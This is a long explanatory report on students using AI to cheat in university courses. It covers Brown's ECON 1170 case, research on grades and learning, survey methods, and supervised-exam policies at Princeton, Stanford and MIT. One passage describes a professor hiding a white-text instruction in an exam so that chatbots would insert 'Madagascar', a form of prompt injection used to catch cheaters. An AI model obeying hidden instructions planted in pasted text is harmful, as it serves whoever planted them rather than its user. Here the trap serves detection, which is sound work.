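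The committee shared its sample statements that month. Instructors did not have to use them, so Brown's basic approach stayed the same. The provost's earlier message, *Potential impact of AI on our academic mission*, already let instructors decide whether to allow AI, as long as they made their rules clear.

Doyle and Michael Littman, the computer scientist who chairs the new committee, discussed the policy in an interview that Brown University (2026) published on August 20. When the interviewer asked what Brown was doing about AI cheating, Littman said there was "nothing we can just implement by fiat" and that the Academic Code committee was continuing to deal with the reports it received. Neither he nor Doyle mentioned ECON 1170.

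Littman also said it was very hard to hold students to a standard that nobody had stated. That is true of courses with no AI policy, but Serrano's students already knew the rule, and his difficulty was proving who had broken it.

Doyle said students now have "the equivalent of the answer key in an envelope in their desk", a comparison he credited to Littman. He said faculty therefore had to think about the right ways to test understanding, but emphasised that they had "full agency" over their own policies. Under this approach, each professor can choose to supervise every exam or keep giving take-home exams.

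Brown planned to consult faculty, students and staff throughout the autumn term of 2026, mainly on whether the university should have a default AI policy for courses whose instructors had not set one. In 2024–25, about two-thirds of courses had no policy set by their instructors.

### The inquiry into ECON 1170

As of early December 2026, no outcome of the inquiry into ECON 1170 is public. Brown has not announced how many students it investigated, whether it held any hearings or whether it penalised anyone. The 53 admissions that The Korea Daily reported are not the committee's findings, and neither Clark's published comments nor the August interview mentions them.

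The person who screens allegations has since changed. Brown University's *Academic Code* page now names Gilda Mossadegh, who served on both GAITL committees, as interim dean for the Code. The committee can also hear cases against former students, including those who have graduated since the midterm.

The lack of news does not mean that Brown dropped the case, because the committee can meet in private and sends its decisions to students by letter. American privacy law also limits what a university may disclose about an individual's record. But Brown could publish totals without naming anyone, as Harvard did in 2013, about five months after announcing its investigation into the take-home exam in "Introduction to Congress".

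## What larger studies and other cases show

One class of 86 students can't show how common AI cheating is, and ECON 1170 was unusual. Larger studies give a better idea, although most measure grades or learning rather than cheating.

### Unsupervised exams before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, professors had fairly good reason to trust unsupervised exams. The best evidence came from spring 2020, when the pandemic sent American students home in the middle of term. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) uses scores from 18 courses at Iowa State University that held supervised exams before the lockdown and unsupervised online exams after it. All 1,998 students took both kinds, so the comparison avoids a selection effect, like that of the 59 students at Brown.

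Chan and Ahn tested whether supervised and unsupervised exams ranked students in the same order. The correlation between the two scores averaged 0.59 and was positive in every course. Even when all exams were supervised, in terms taught fully in person, the correlation between scores from the first and second halves was only 0.74. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other can account for, about 35% for 0.59 and 55% for 0.74. When Chan and Ahn compared the same nine courses in both kinds of term, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.74, and the difference could have been chance.

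Chan and Ahn also checked whether weaker students, who have the most to gain from cheating, had cheated more than others. If so, those students' supervised scores should have been poor predictors of their online scores. Chan and Ahn found no sign of this and concluded that cheating was either uncommon or didn't help much. They could not rule out that nearly everyone had cheated.

Newton objected that the higher average on the online exams was itself evidence of cheating. *Reply to Newton* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) answered that a professor can adjust for a higher average by moving the grade cutoffs or asking harder questions, as long as the exam still ranks students correctly. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* describes an analysis of 49 studies from 2001 to 2017 in which people scored, on average, only a fifth of a standard deviation higher on unsupervised tests. That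 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

Chatbots undermine Chan and Ahn's explanation for why cheating had so little effect. The researchers argued that students who have fallen behind get little help from a textbook or a search engine because they don't understand the material well enough to find the answer. But a student can paste a question into ChatGPT without understanding it. SciTechDaily reports that the researchers themselves called AI writing tools a game-changer that could make students much harder to evaluate.

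Moving the grade cutoffs would no longer help much either. At least 40 of the 86 students scored 100 on Serrano's midterm, and no cutoff can separate students with the same score. The Iowa State exams were also much shorter, averaging about 80 minutes compared with eleven hours at Brown, and many of the Iowa State students had little experience with online exams and perhaps with cheating on them.

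### Grades at a large Texas university

In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (2026), Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for the effect of ChatGPT on course grades. He used data on 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, from every autumn term between 2018 and 2025. He does not name the university, but he told Axios that he chose it because its grade data are public (*The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework*, 2026). Texas also requires public universities to post their syllabi.

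Chirikov took each course's syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and had a language model list the tasks that students had to do. The share of those tasks that involved writing or coding was his measure of the course's exposure to AI. He then compared how grades changed in more and less exposed courses. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Anything that raised grades equally across the university, such as a general softening of standards, affects both groups and cancels out. In simplified form, his model is

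share of A grades = the course's usual level + the year's effect + *β* × exposure

where exposure runs from 0 to 1 and the last term applies only from 2023 onwards. He estimated *β* at 13 percentage points. Before ChatGPT, grades in the two kinds of course had followed similar trends, which makes the comparison more believable.

The 13-point jump is the estimated difference between a course made up entirely of writing and programming tasks and a course with none, so The Decoder overstates the result by reporting it as the jump in courses heavy on such tasks. Exposure in the average course was 0.24, which puts the estimated effect of AI there at about three points. The average share of A grades across all the courses rose from 44% to 48%. The result mostly reflects writing, because coding made up only about 1% of tasks in the average course, and the estimate for coding alone was too imprecise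 to be of much use.

The rise came mainly from courses where much of the graded work was unsupervised. Where take-home work counted for less than the median of 30% of the grade, exposure to AI made almost no difference. Where it counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger, with a margin of error from about 4 to 29 points. If AI had simply helped students learn, or if stronger students had moved into the exposed courses, grades should have risen in exam-heavy courses too. Chirikov counts take-home exams as homework, so ECON 1170 would probably have been 100% homework under Serrano's original plan.

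Chirikov also tested whether grades rose in courses with more oral presentations, where a chatbot is less help. He found no statistically significant effect, but the check is weak because his estimate was six points, with a margin of error wide enough to include 13.

The study does not measure cheating, because Chirikov had no data on which students used AI or whether their instructors allowed it. By autumn 2025, 63% of the courses had an AI policy, and some of those policies presumably permitted it. A student who used a chatbot with permission and got an A would raise the figures as much as one who broke the rules. No one retested the students to see what they had learned, either. Chirikov's results are good evidence that grades for unsupervised work have become a poorer guide to what students can do, at least at one university. He told Axios that he believes the same is happening across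 higher education.

He cites some support from an Israeli university, where Hausman and colleagues found in 2025 that grades rose and bunched together in courses with take-home assessment once AI became available. The scores on Serrano's midterm were also high and bunched together. But Chirikov cautions that the take-home and exam-based courses in Israel may have differed in other ways.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

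*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used closed-book exam scores for individual students and the month in which each student started using AI, neither of which Chirikov had. It followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county in central China for up to 30 months. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the students when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had used it by then.

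Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in each user's scores with the change among students who never started. The two groups had almost identical scores before the users began.

| Outcome | Change after starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | Up 18% after about six months |
| Time per homework assignment | Down from 64 minutes to about 45 |
| Monthly closed-book exams | Down 20% after about six months |
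| Entrance exams, average for all users | Down about 7% |
| Entrance exams, after at least two years of use | Down 18% (college) and 24% (high school) |

The score percentages are relative to the average among students who were not using AI. If that average was 70, a 20% fall would take a typical student to 56. The Decoder reports entrance-exam losses of 18 to 24%, but those figures apply only to students who had used AI for two years or more.

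About 81% of the users finished their homework much faster than the fastest non-users, got the kind of scores a chatbot would get, and did badly in exams. Strömberg and colleagues infer that these students were handing their homework to AI. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did nearly as well in exams, although their homework scores suggest they were using AI too.

The biggest weakness is that students chose when to start using AI. A teenager who had lost interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month, and the drop in scores would then look like an effect of AI. The researchers reply that scores almost never fell this sharply without AI. Only five students who were not using it had their scores fall by more than 20% in six months. Students also had to remember when they had started, although teachers told them to check the registration dates of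 their accounts. The entrance-exam results are less certain than the monthly ones because each student takes such exams only once or twice, so the researchers could not check for a trend in those scores before the student started using AI.

The size of the effect also calls for some caution. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, whereas most school programmes that researchers test move scores by a small fraction of a standard deviation. The effect looks so large partly because averaging seven to nine subjects shrinks the spread between students. It is about half as large when measured against the spread within a single subject. An experiment with about 1,000 Turkish high-school students, which Strömberg and colleagues cite, found a similar percentage loss. Students who had practised with a chatbot that gave direct answers scored 17% lower on a closed-book maths exam. The researchers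 assigned the chatbot at random, so a loss of interest in school can't explain the result.

The Chinese study is therefore strong evidence of lost learning. Whether the students were also cheating depends on what their teachers allowed them to use for homework.

The study of Chinese teenagers may help explain the low scores on Serrano's final. A 20% drop from 65, the lowest earlier average, would give 52, not far above his class's average of 48.6. The match may be a coincidence, since Chinese teenagers differ from Brown undergraduates, but the study makes it more plausible that some students did badly in May because they had used ChatGPT to do their homework. However, lost learning can't explain the midterm average of 96.

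### How many students admit to cheating

Serrano's estimate of at least 50 cheaters is high compared with research at Cornell University, which found less AI cheating than anecdotes suggest. The research found AI cheating among 26% of students who used AI daily and 7% of those who used it monthly. Even if all 86 students in ECON 1170 had used AI daily, a 26% rate would mean about 22 cheaters.

Both estimates could be right. An average over many students includes people who had little chance to cheat, or little need to. Serrano's students had an unusually good chance to cheat and a hard exam. But the Cornell figures are a reason to doubt that ECON 1170 is typical of American universities.

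Other surveys have found higher rates. *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (2025) cites one by Paustian and Slinger in which 39% of students admitted using AI to answer exam or quiz questions and 7% admitted using it to write entire assignments. The results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Students who say they used AI on a quiz may include some whose instructor allowed it, and students who don't think of what they did as cheating won't report it when asked about "cheating."

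Researchers usually try to get honest answers by making the survey anonymous. For *Early Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Computing Education* (2024), researchers emailed all the computer science students at a small American university. They asked for no names, only for degree level and years enrolled. Students who wanted to enter a draw for a $25 gift card gave their email address on a separate form. Even so, the researchers thought the main limitation was that students might hide behaviour that looked like cheating, for fear of repercussions. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) describes a pilot study that began with the question of whether students would admit to cheating in a survey at all.

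Surveys can undercount cheating if cheaters are less likely to respond than honest students, or if some of those who respond deny it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 students cheated. Half of the 700 honest students answer the survey, but only a quarter of the cheaters do, and a third of those deny cheating. The researchers then get 425 answers, including 50 admissions, and report that about 12% of students cheated instead of the true 30%.

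Some surveys protect students further by adding chance to the answers. In the simplest version, each student secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they have done, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If *q* is the share who cheated, then

share answering "yes" = ½ + ½ × *q*

so if 60% answer "yes", *q* is 20%. No single "yes" gives anyone away, which should make honesty easier. The drawback is a less precise estimate. With 400 students, the margin of error in this example is about ten points either way, compared with four for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The method also can't do anything about students who ignore the survey.

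### The Stanford review of AI and learning

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published the AI Hub for Education's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, which covers studies that can test cause and effect. They found only 52 such studies in a collection of 1,686 papers. "K-12" refers to the school years before university, but most of the newly added studies took place at universities or colleges.

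A review found that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they used it to produce work for them, although neither use helped consistently. Schwartz (2026), who covered the review for the American news outlet Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, noted that nearly all the promising uses came with caveats.

One of the studies, by Rismanchian and colleagues, compared two types of practice problem on an online maths platform. Students could easily paste text problems into a chatbot, while problems that relied on graphs were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on text problems relative to graph problems, and they also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. A weaker group of students or a stressful exam room should have affected both types of problem, so neither explains the difference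 well. Both explanations are harder to rule out for the scores in Serrano's course.

The review also includes results that favour AI. In two studies, American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI. In one of these studies, students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better essays while they had access to it but lost that advantage when they later wrote an essay without it. That part of the analysis was exploratory, and it does not prove that the way students used AI caused the difference.

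Few of the studies followed students for long. Some found that learning gains lasted between three days and a week, which is much too short to draw conclusions about a whole course. More enthusiastic summaries of the research may also be unreliable. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reported on a review that found fatal flaws in recent favorable meta-analyses of AI in education, which pool the results of many studies.

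### Alcorn State and UNAM

Jason Gibson, a historian at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, used a hidden instruction in a midterm to catch students using AI. "I just got tired of reading AI responses," he told Funk (2026), in *History Professor Sneaks Hidden Text Into Assignment*. According to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026), part of the exam was an online discussion post about the Industrial Revolution. Gibson added an instruction to the question, in white text on a white background, to include the word "Madagascar" in the answer. Students could not normally see it, but anyone who copied the whole question into a chatbot copied the instruction too. 설 (2026), in *시험지에 '이 방법'으로 함정 숨겨놨더니⋯AI 쓴 학생 줄줄이 적발*, reports that the word appeared in the answers of 32 of the 35 students. One wrote that "Madagascar flowed sideways through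 the afternoon". Gibson gave the 32 no marks for the question and invited them to appeal. Two did, and one succeeded by pointing to dark mode, presumably because white text can become visible on a dark screen.

Gibson had much better evidence against individual students than Serrano did. An honest student might write a clumsy proof by contradiction, but hardly anyone would mention Madagascar by chance in an essay on the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that 90% of cheaters and one in 1,000 honest students would do so. Even if only one student in ten had cheated, about 99% of those who mentioned Madagascar would be cheaters. The figure for Serrano's odd proof was 40%, using the percentages assumed earlier. The trap can still catch an innocent student who sees the instruction and follows it, and a blind student's screen reader might read it aloud, so Gibson was right to allow appeals. It also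 misses anyone who retypes the question or reads the chatbot's answer before handing it in.

The National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) had a much larger case but weaker evidence about individuals. In May and June 2026, more than 158,000 people took its entrance exam, which was online for the first time. Mexico News Daily's *Inside the massive cheating scandal shaking UNAM, Mexico's top university* (2026) reports that 29.3% of candidates for medicine got more than 100 of the 120 questions right, up from 9% the year before. For law, the share rose from 3.7% to almost 19%. The exam software monitored candidates by camera and microphone but could not stop them from using a second device. UNAM annulled about 2% of the exams, suspended enrolment and appointed 16 experts to investigate. Raúl Rojas, who teaches AI and statistics, concluded from the scores that almost half of the candidates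 had cheated. At the time of the article, nobody had proved how many had cheated, and one applicant whose exam UNAM had annulled said he got his high score by studying.

The jump in UNAM's scores resembles Serrano's first clue, which was results far better than in earlier years. If honest candidates for medicine did as well as those of 2025 and every cheater got more than 100 questions right, about 22% of the candidates cheated. Rojas's estimate of almost half would fit the same figures if only about half of the cheaters scored that high. An easier exam or a stronger group of candidates would lower both estimates, though Rojas thought the change was too large for either to explain.

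The scores also can't show how people cheated. The exam was open for 17 days, which gave candidates time to pass on or sell questions, and some may have had another person take the test for them. Serrano could compare his students' answers with ChatGPT's and then with their own work under supervision. UNAM had no supervised scores for the same candidates, some of whom were protesting on its main campus for an in-person exam.

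## The return to supervised exams

Like the protesters at UNAM, Serrano wanted supervised, in-person exams. In the spring he had to change the exam format mid-course, which he did with his dean's approval, according to *Brown Professor Suspects Most of His Class Used AI to Cheat* (Whitford, 2026). He set the rules for the 2026–27 year in advance. He told Gioino that he had given up take-home exams for good and that weekly homework would not count toward the final grade, because students can do it with AI.

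### Homework without marks

Homework was apparently worth 20% of the grade in spring 2026. If there were ten problem sets, as in an earlier run of the course, each was worth two points out of 100. Students had spent hours on each one, but a chatbot can write passable answers in minutes, so even two points could tempt a busy student to use one. If homework didn't count toward the grade, students would gain no marks by copying it.

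Students may not do ungraded problem sets at all. Proofs take practice, and students who reviewed the course thought the problem sets were hard but important preparation for the exams. A student with a graded essay due on Friday will probably write that first and put off the ungraded proofs, perhaps until the week of the exam.

The loss may be smaller than it looks. A copied problem set earned the same two points as an honest one, so apart from conscience and the risk of getting caught, students' only reason to do the work themselves was to prepare for the exam. That reason is stronger now that supervised exams presumably decide the whole grade. The change hurts students who would never have copied but needed a weekly deadline to keep up. It also will not stop all use of AI, since Sylvia Kuo saw suspicious answers even in homework that she graded only on effort.

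More frequent supervised tests would bring back some of the pressure to practise. Students who reviewed ECON 1170 had suggested a second midterm. Christopher Makler gave closed-book midterms in the fourth and seventh weeks of Stanford's *Economic Analysis I* in spring 2025, partly as practice and partly to show students whether they needed to study differently. If a student missed one, Makler put more weight on the other exams instead of writing another test.

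### Princeton's vote

Princeton students had taken exams without supervisors since 1893. Under the Honor Code, they signed a pledge and were required to report classmates who cheated, and a student-run Honor Committee judged the cases. In *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations*, Jarrett and Gordin (2026) asked the faculty to add supervisors.

Gordin, the dean of the college, explained that students can now cheat with a small device that their neighbours may not notice. Students who do notice have reportedly become afraid of being shamed on social media, so many report anonymously, which makes cases hard to follow up. Faculty had also replaced many take-home exams with in-class ones since the pandemic, and especially since AI tools arrived in late 2022, so more exams relied on students alone to watch for cheating.

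Bonette (2026) reported in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* that Princeton's faculty approved the change on May 11 with one vote against. Since July 1, teaching staff have had to supervise all in-class exams.

Supervisors stay in the room, note anything suspicious and report it to the Honor Committee, but do not interfere with students during the exam. The committee weighs their evidence by the same standards as any other witness's. Students still sign the pledge. Gordin accepted that supervision would not eradicate cheating, but expected it to deter some students. He also thought a supervisor's observations could help the committee identify cheaters and avoid convicting honest students.

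Students were less united than the faculty. Bonette reports that 50.1% of 806 surveyed students favoured supervision and 44.9% opposed it. Jarrett and Gordin told the faculty that a majority was in favour or indifferent, which is true but makes the support sound stronger than it was. Even if the 806 were a random sample, the five-point gap could be due to chance.

Many opponents thought supervision would damage trust. James Wright, a 1958 graduate, wrote in response to Bonette's article that the code had bound students together for more than a century. Another graduate, Murphy Sewall, blamed cheating on stress and wanted the faculty to design better assessments instead. In September, *Can honor survive the 21st century?* (2026), a guest essay in The Daily Princetonian, argued that the main issue was what kind of community students were willing to live in, rather than where or how they took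 exams.

Trust of this kind burdens honest students, who must either report classmates who cheat or watch them get ahead. If they are too frightened to report anyone, the pledge protects nobody. A supervisor takes over part of the duty to report cheating, and the pledge can stay in place.

It is hard to tell how many students cheated in Princeton's exam rooms. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What’s Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*, the Honor Committee found seven students responsible for using unauthorised material during in-person exams between 2015 and 2020, and 14 between 2020 and 2025. In a 2025 survey, 25% of arts and science seniors and 37% of engineering seniors said they had used a language model on an assignment when it was not allowed. The survey covered assignments, so it can't show how many exam cheats the committee missed, but it suggests that 14 cases in five years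 is a poor guide to students' behaviour.

The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) appeared on September 29, too early in the first term of supervised exams to show whether supervision works.

At Middlebury College in Vermont, which has an honour code, the economics department has supervised exams since 2014, but a proposal to allow supervision across the college failed in December 2025, according to AACRAO, an association of American registrars and admissions officers.

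### Stanford's pilot

Stanford tested supervision before adopting it. Its honour code had also barred professors from supervising exams and expected students to report each other. In 2023, the undergraduate senate voted against a new version of the code because it included plans to study supervision. Stanford (2023) reported that when members of the faculty senate asked why, the undergraduates' representative said faculty should have "faith in the students".

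The study went ahead anyway, and its trial began in spring 2024. Stanford's *AIWG Proctoring Pilot Guidelines* (2025) required supervisors to take a training course and barred them from treating stretching or fidgeting alone as suspicious. Instructors could not lower a grade for suspected cheating until the student had accepted responsibility or the university had reached a finding.

Participating courses also had to assign seats. Stanford's *AIWG Exam Integrity Best Practices* (2025) explains that this makes it harder for friends to plan to sit together and lets an instructor compare a suspicious exam with those of students sitting nearby. A seating plan would have been useful for examining the "absolutely identical" midterms in Serrano's course if students had taken them in person.

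By April 2026, the undergraduate senate had changed its mind and approved supervision. The faculty senate approved it unanimously on April 23. According to Stanford's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), instructors in the trial had reported that supervision helped them assess what students had learned and reduced students' frustration. These are participants' impressions, and the university's account of the meeting gives no figures for how much cheating fell.

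Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemistry lecturer who co-chaired the working group behind the trial, argued that the old system placed an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who felt they had to cheat to keep up or report their peers. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Supervision changes the payoffs by making cheating riskier, and it reassures honest students that their classmates face the same risk.

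Stanford has allowed instructors to supervise exams since September 1 but does not require it. The working group strongly recommends that instructors hold high-stakes exams in person and supervise them. Like Brown, Stanford leaves the choice to instructors, but its advice is much firmer.

### MIT's warning about exams

Supervised exams were already normal at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so its committee on AI was more concerned about relying on them too much. The committee acknowledged in its August report that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written undergraduate assignment, including proofs (MIT, 2026). Many instructors had responded by giving exams more weight.

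The committee warned that this reduces students' incentive to work on long problem sets, the same risk Serrano is taking with ungraded homework. It also worried that an MIT degree, long a sign that a graduate can solve hard problems that need prolonged thought, would come to show only that they were good at exams. It recommended oral exams, portfolios of work from the whole term, and take-home assignments followed by a conversation in class.

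The committee opposed limiting the number of As because that would increase the temptation to use AI. It advised against relying on AI detectors and called the current software for locking down students' computers during exams buggy and error-prone.

Instructors may ignore these recommendations. Levy (2026), who chairs the MIT faculty, told colleagues in *AI use policy and resources for instructors* that MIT would have no university-wide requirement for course AI policies in autumn 2026. Levy gave them four policies to choose from, ranging from unrestricted use to a complete ban.

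### Comparing the formats

Professors elsewhere also have good reason to look for alternatives. In a student newspaper's survey of more than 460 Harvard faculty members, nearly two-thirds said AI had harmed their courses, up from 42% a year earlier (Whitford, 2026, *2 in 3 Harvard Professors Say AI Has Negative Impact*).

The table compares four formats for a class of 86. The staff times are rough estimates based on 20 minutes to mark each written answer and 20 minutes for each oral exam.

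| Format | What it measures | Staff time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten supervised exam | What students can recall and work out alone in a few hours | 29 hours of marking, plus supervision | Slow writers run out of time; hidden devices |
| Oral exam | Whether students can explain and defend an argument | 29 hours | Nerves, uneven questioning, questions that leak |
| Take-home work with an oral defence | Long, careful work, and whether the student understands it | 57 hours | Students can memorise an explanation of a chatbot's answer |
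| Assignment that allows AI | How well students direct and check a chatbot | 29 hours of marking, plus regular redesign | The chatbot does everything, so scores bunch at the top |

#### Oral exams

Examining the 86 students in ECON 1170 individually, for 20 minutes each, would take about 29 hours, or nearly four eight-hour days without a break. A second examiner, to make the grading fairer, would double the staff time.

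Giving 86 oral exams of 20 minutes each takes as long as marking 86 written exams at the same pace, and an examiner can settle an oral grade on the spot. But several assistants can share the marking of written exams and do it at any hour, whereas an oral exam needs an appointment. Twenty minutes is only enough for one or two proofs, so luck with the questions matters more than in a three-hour exam. Students examined on Monday can also tell those examined on Thursday what to expect, so the professor needs many questions of similar difficulty.

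Oral exams are impractical largely because the class is unusually big. A class of 30, the most Serrano had taught in this course before 2026, would need ten hours of them. If he is right that take-home exams attracted the extra students, supervised exams should bring the class back to a size where oral exams are practical.

#### Take-home work with a defence

This format comes closest to what Serrano liked about take-home exams. Students can still spend a day on a hard proof, but then have to explain it. If this defence counts towards the grade, a student who cannot explain an answer loses marks, and the professor does not have to prove where the answer came from.

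The oral defence has to count for enough of the grade, though. Powers (2026), who teaches economics at the University of Illinois, includes a live oral part in each online exam this autumn, with questions about one of the readings. It is worth 10% of the exam, so a student who got full marks on the written part and zero on the oral would still score 90%. A stricter professor could give credit only for answers that the student can defend.

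Questioning a random sample would take less time. In the earlier example with Brown's usual minimum penalty, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the risk of getting caught exceeded about 21%. Questioning 22 of the 86 students, chosen at random after they had handed in their work, would take a little over seven hours and give each student a 26% chance of selection. That would be enough if every selected cheater failed the questioning. If one in five of them passed, the risk would fall to 20.5%, slightly below the threshold.

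#### Handwritten exams and assignments that allow AI

Handwritten exams are familiar and let everyone answer the same questions at once, but they need rooms and people to supervise them. Caltech's *Guide to Proctored Exams* warns instructors that they may not have enough teaching assistants to cover every room. Undergraduates there can work as assistants for at most 12 hours a week, so an instructor might have to shorten the exam.

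AI may eventually reduce the cost of marking. Princeton's physics department experimented with using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to mark final exams, while faculty marked them by hand for the actual grades. The Daily Princetonian's *Physics department concludes AI grading experiment, shares mixed results* (2026) reports some inconsistencies between the two sets of marks. MIT's committee found that students resent getting feedback only from a machine on work they did themselves.

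Teachers don't have to police AI use in assignments that allow it, and such assignments suit some subjects well. MIT cites its advanced software engineering course, where students with AI coding tools can now build something close to a commercial product in one term. These assignments suit a proof course less well. Serrano could test whether students understood ChatGPT's needlessly long proof by asking them for a simpler one, but a newer chatbot might be able to simplify it too.

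### Objections to supervised exams

#### Speed

Timed exams reward speed as well as understanding of the subject. Dartmouth's *Exams and Proctoring*, a guide for teachers, points out that a timed, handwritten essay on literature also tests handwriting, recall, time management and fine motor control.

Typing can widen the differences in writing speed. Sag cites a study in which law students typed between 21 and 108 words a minute, so the fastest was about five times as fast as the slowest. By hand, the fastest writers are only about twice as fast as the slowest. He recommends a strict word limit, such as 1,500 words for a three-hour exam. The slowest typist in the study would need about 71 minutes to type that much and the fastest about 14, so even the slowest would have nearly two hours left to think.

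A word limit makes less difference in a proof exam, where students spend most of their time looking for the argument, but the professor can ask fewer questions. Serrano could give students three hours for an exam he expects to take two, which would keep some of the benefit of a take-home exam without giving up supervision.

#### Disability

Some disabled students need more time, a separate room or a different way to write. When Serrano was at college, he could not read his own handwriting, so a blue book would have been a poor way to test him.

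Exams in separate rooms need supervisors too. Sag has heard from students that others boasted of using AI in rooms where nobody was watching. He acknowledges that this is hearsay but thinks it is a serious problem if students believe it. Stanford's testing centre supervises exams for students with approved accommodations. When the faculty senate discussed the centre in April, Poehlmann said that it needed to expand quickly and that the arrangements were "a huge ask on faculty".

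Extra exam time for some students is also disputed. In one of Sag's courses, a third of the students received it, usually 50% more than the standard time. He argues that more time helps almost everyone in a rushed exam, so students without it feel unfairly treated and have a reason to seek a diagnosis. Removing time pressure for the whole class would ease this without taking time away from students who need it. It would not replace other accommodations, such as Braille papers or a quiet room.

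#### Work that takes longer than three hours

A three-hour exam cannot test whether someone can write a research paper or carry out a long project. Even Sag, who thinks take-home exams are no longer viable for ordinary law courses, has no easy answer for seminars or legal writing.

Universities are trying ways to keep such work. MIT suggests that students write early drafts by hand in class, meet deadlines throughout the project and submit a record of earlier versions. Palmer (2026) reports in *New in AI* that the University of Chicago is creating a space to help students develop their own ideas and write in their own voice, with and without AI.

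Several MIT instructors wanted rooms where students could do extended exams or assignments without AI. Such rooms would suit hard proofs, but supervising one for the length of Serrano's midterm would take 11 staff hours. Splitting the exam over two days would be easier on everyone, but students could ask a chatbot for help overnight. They would still have to understand the answer well enough to write it out the next day.

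#### Wearable devices

Svrluga reports that some glasses and calculators now contain cameras and AI, and that a professor may not notice a student using them. Supervised exams are therefore less secure than they were when the main risks were notes and copying from a neighbour.

Stanford bans smart devices from exams unless the instructor allows them, and students must switch them off and put them in a bag. Anyone who wears prescription smart glasses must bring an ordinary pair. These rules work only if supervisors can recognise the devices, which will get harder as the devices look more like ordinary ones.

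Even so, a student who uses a hidden device in front of a supervisor might be seen, a risk that Serrano's students did not face at home. Cheating is even harder in an oral exam, because the examiner is watching the student and can ask an unexpected question. Supervising students through their own computers is much less effective. Stanford strongly discourages it, and it could not stop candidates at UNAM from using a second device.
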